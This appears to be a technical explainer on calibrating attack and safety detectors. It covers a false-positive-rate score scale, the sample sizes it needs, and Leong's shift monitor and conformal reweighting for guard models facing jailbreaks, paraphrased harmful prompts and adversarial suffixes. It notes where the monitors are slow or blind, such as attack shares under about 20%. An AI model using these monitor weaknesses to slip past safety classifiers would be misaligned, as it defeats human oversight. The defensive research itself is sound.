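For each release, an engineer runs the new detector on harmless inputs it wasn't trained on and ranks the raw scores. Suppose there are 100,000 inputs and the 1,000th highest score is 0.81. About 1% of harmless inputs score at least 0.81, so the engineer converts 0.81 to a published score of 0.30, which marks the 1% rate in every release. If the 1,000th highest score was 0.62 in the previous release, 0.62 was published as 0.30. The customer's threshold stays at 0.30 in both releases.

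The share attached to each rank needs a small correction. The $k$-th highest of $n$ scores has $k/n$ of the sample at or above it, but the engineer chose that threshold by looking at the same sample, and new cases reach it slightly less often. Berlin uses the formula

$$\frac{k - 0.3175}{n + 0.365}$$

which approximates the median of the true rate. For the 50th highest of 50,000 scores, this changes the estimate by about 0.6%. Chance alone can move it by about 28%, so the correction matters much less than the size of the sample.

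A first curve through these points gives the raw score for any rate. The software uses it to find the raw scores at about 10,000 fixed rates, from 100% down to one in ten billion, and pairs each with the published score for that rate. A second curve through those pairs converts raw scores to published ones, and only this curve ships with the detector. It took up less than 200 kilobytes whether Berlin fitted it to a thousand harmless cases or ten million. The first curve is a straight-line extrapolation below the lowest rate that the sample can support, so a published score of 0.95 means little if the sample held 10,000 cases.

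### Why not publish a probability?

Temperature scaling and similar corrections also put different releases on a common scale, that of probabilities. *Classifier Calibration* (a paper on cybersecurity threat scores, not the survey of the same name) gives this as one of the main reasons to calibrate. But a probability depends on how common attacks are. If a raw score is $L$ times as likely to come from an attack as from a harmless case, and attacks make up a share $\pi$ of the traffic, the probability of an attack is

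$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}}$$

With a likelihood ratio of $L = 100$, the probability that a case is an attack is 0.99 if half of the traffic is attacks and about 0.50 if 1% is. Calibrating a detector that outputs probabilities therefore requires labelled attacks in realistic proportions, which are hard to get when attackers keep changing their methods. Measuring the false-positive rate requires only harmless cases.

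Scores also mean different things on the two scales. On Berlin's scale, a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that an attack is as likely as not. Chow's rule sets the threshold by comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a review, so an operator who follows it needs the probability of an attack, which this score doesn't give. The conversion leaves the order of the cases unchanged, as temperature scaling does with two classes.

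### How many harmless cases a low rate needs

Suppose a threshold really flags a share $p$ of harmless cases. In a sample of $n$ harmless cases, the measured share will usually fall within $2\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ of $p$ (this is the approximate 95% range). When $p$ is small, $1-p$ is close to 1 and the half-width is about $2\sqrt{p/n}$. To keep it below a fraction $r$ of the target rate, set $2\sqrt{p/n} = rp$ and solve for $n$:

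$$n = \frac{4}{r^2 p}$$

Under the rule, estimating a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value (0.75% to 1.25%) takes $4/(0.0625 \times 0.01) = 6{,}400$ harmless cases.

| Target rate | Within a half | Within a quarter | Within a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 640 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |

The rule is easier to remember as a count of false alarms. Multiplying both sides by $p$ shows that the sample must contain about $4/r^2$ of them, whatever the target rate. That means 16 for a precision of a half, 64 for a quarter and 400 for a tenth.

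Comparing two releases combines their errors. If each has its own sample of 6,400 harmless cases, their actual rates at a published score of 0.30 could differ by about 35% of the target ($\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.25^2}$), even if nothing went wrong.

### One detector, one dataset

Berlin tested the method on 284,807 European card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. The detector was a logistic regression trained on 30% of the transactions. Berlin set the scale using 59,706 of the remaining harmless transactions and checked it on another 139,315.

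| Published score | Target rate | Raw score | Measured rate on new transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.0008 | 10.053% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 0.0036 | 1.023% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.0207 | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.9993 | 0.0093% |

The measured rate was within 2.3% of the target for target rates down to 0.1%, and within 7.2% at 0.01%. A customer would want the conversion because three of the four raw-score thresholds lie below 0.03 and the fourth is almost 1.

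The measured errors are smaller than the method can guarantee. By Berlin's rule, 59,706 harmless cases are enough to estimate a rate of 0.1% only to within about 26%, so the measured error of half a per cent was partly luck, and another random split would probably give a larger one. The 0.01% result rests on 13 transactions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.005% to 0.016%. It also conflicts with another passage in the paper, according to which 24 harmless transactions in the fitting sample share the highest score. If so, any threshold that flags anything in that sample must flag at least 0.04% of it, yet the paper reports a rate of 0.01% there. One of the two must be wrong, so the 0.01% result is best left aside.

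Berlin fitted the scale to one version of one detector and didn't test a sequence of releases. The argument that scores stay comparable after retraining is that each release gets its own fit to the same table. That reasoning is sound as long as each fit has enough harmless cases, but nobody has yet shown that it works with a detector that changed between releases.

The scale also doesn't measure detection. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the fraud detector caught 83% of the fraud. If the next release caught only 60%, a threshold of 0.50 would still flag one harmless transaction in a thousand, and the customer would see no difference in false alarms. Berlin leaves detection out on purpose and expects engineers to compare the detection rates of candidate models before release, which still requires labelled attacks.

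Berlin doesn't discuss a further problem for providers with many customers. The fixed rates apply to the harmless traffic in the provider's sample. If a customer's users write unusual but harmless text, far more than 1% of it could score above 0.30. Similarly, the probes that Shire and Kim studied flagged harmless prompts with alarming words far more often than ordinary ones.

### When harmless traffic changes

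Even a perfect fit goes out of date if harmless traffic changes after the release. Berlin calls this a problem of fresh data that affects any calibration method. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) reports that DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned to detect harmful prompts, scored 62% of a set of creative-writing prompts above 0.5. Suppose a classifier like this flags 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, and creative writing grows from nothing to 5% of the harmless traffic. If the prompts Leong tested are harmless, the false-positive rate rises to about 4%.

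Leong tested a monitor that watches for such changes without labels. It keeps the most recent 100 or 200 scores and compares them with a fixed reference set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$. If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, $D$ is at least 0.30. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of ordinary harmless prompts, recorded the highest $D$ in each, and set the alarm near the top of those values.

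The main experiment covered four classifiers (DeBERTa, the similar Text-Moderation, and two larger guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma) and five kinds of change, including paraphrased harmful prompts and known jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a chatbot's safety training). Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs, and Leong counted 694 of them (86.8%) as valid. In the other 106, the alarm came before the change or the monitor also raised one on a matching stream with no change.

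With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. With both window sizes combined, the average delay ranged from about 24 prompts for DeBERTa on jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on text that mixes languages. On unchanged streams of 500 prompts, the false-alarm rate was between 2.0% and 9.5%, depending on the classifier. A service that handles 100,000 prompts a day would process 200 such streams, so it would get roughly 4 to 19 false alarms a day. Raising the alarm level would reduce false alarms but lengthen the delay.

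These streams were an easy test. The changed prompts were mostly harmful and arrived all at once after a run of purely harmless ones, so the monitor mostly had to detect a sudden rise in attacks. In a simulation that mixed changed and unchanged prompts, at least 20% had to be changed for the monitor to raise an alarm in 80% of runs, with a delay of about 365 prompts. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of 4% after about 930 prompts. But when Leong ran CUSUM twice on mixed harmless traffic, it raised false alarms on every stream in one run and on 6.6% of streams in the other.

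The main monitor also did worse on mixed traffic. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture of chat, code, fiction and other sources. Resetting the alarm level on representative traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. The monitor also measures something slightly different from the false-positive rate, which is what matters to an operator with Berlin's scale. A wave of attacks changes the scores and sets off the alarm but doesn't change the false-positive rate.

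Where people review every flagged case, their verdicts give a more direct check. If attacks are rare, nearly all traffic is harmless, so dividing the number of flagged cases that reviewers clear by total traffic gives roughly the false-positive rate. By the sample-size rule, 64 cleared cases are enough to estimate that rate to within a quarter of its value. This works only for thresholds above which reviewers check every case. A system that blocks requests automatically gets no verdicts unless reviewers check a sample of the blocked ones.

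### Conformal prediction after an alarm

Leong's second method tries to adjust decisions as soon as the monitor raises an alarm. It uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels for each case, as in the earlier study of chemical compounds. An engineer takes $n$ labelled cases and computes for each one how badly the classifier did:

$$\alpha_i = 1 - (\text{probability given to the true label})$$

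To include the true label at least 90% of the time, the engineer sorts these values from low to high and takes number $0.9\,(n+1)$, rounded up, as the cut-off $\hat q$. With 300 cases, that is the 271st value. The set for a new case then contains every label with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$. If $\hat q$ is 0.70, a label needs a probability of at least 30%. A prompt with a 5% probability of being harmful gets only the label "harmless", and the system decides alone. A prompt with a 45% probability gets both labels and goes to a reviewer.

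If the new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, on average, however badly calibrated the classifier is. Researchers usually call this share coverage, but that word already means the share of cases decided without review, so "inclusion rate" is clearer. Selective risk can exceed 10% even with a 90% inclusion rate. If 40% of the cases get both labels, those sets always contain the true label, so all the failures fall among the other 60%, where up to one decision in six could be wrong.

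The guarantee no longer holds when the traffic changes. The standard remedy, from earlier work by Tibshirani and colleagues, gives more weight to labelled cases that resemble the new traffic and recomputes the cut-off. Leong found the weights by training a second classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones using their activations, and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10. The table gives the inclusion rate in per cent before and after reweighting.

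| Classifier | Before the change | Jailbreaks | Paraphrases | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91 | 82.5 → 98.5 | 39.5 → 78.5 | 58.5 → 60.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 88 | 79 → 81 | 36.5 → 37 | 90 → 90 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89 | 54 → 56 | 17.5 → 19 | 63 → 73 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5 | 69 → 76.5 | 19 → 19.5 | 47 → 53 |

Reweighting helped DeBERTa a lot on paraphrases but did little for the other three classifiers. Each prompt has hundreds or thousands of activations, so with only a few hundred prompts the second classifier could separate old from new perfectly. It found no labelled cases that resembled the new traffic, so they all got the minimum weight of 0.1, and equal weights have almost no effect. The small gains that remain come at least partly from the formula, which gives the new case a fixed weight of 1. This moves the cut-off from the 271st value to the 279th and makes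 the sets slightly larger.

In a control with no change in traffic, the second classifier still separated two random groups of Text-Moderation's reference prompts with 94% accuracy on its training prompts, but its AUROC on held-out prompts was 0.53, close to chance. Compressing the activations to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised the inclusion rate on jailbreaks to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights of both collapsed again. Leong didn't measure the inclusion rate on the other kinds of change.

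Even the successes are hard to interpret, because all the labelled cases were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful. With only harmless cases, the cut-off works like a threshold with a 10% false-positive rate, and the figures after the change mostly measure how many harmful prompts scored high enough to get the label "harmful". That is closer to a detection rate than to a test of the guarantee. Leong also didn't measure how many labels the sets contained. Putting both labels in every set would give an inclusion rate of 100% and send every case to a reviewer, so DeBERTa's rise from 39.5% to 78.5% could have come with a much longer review queue.
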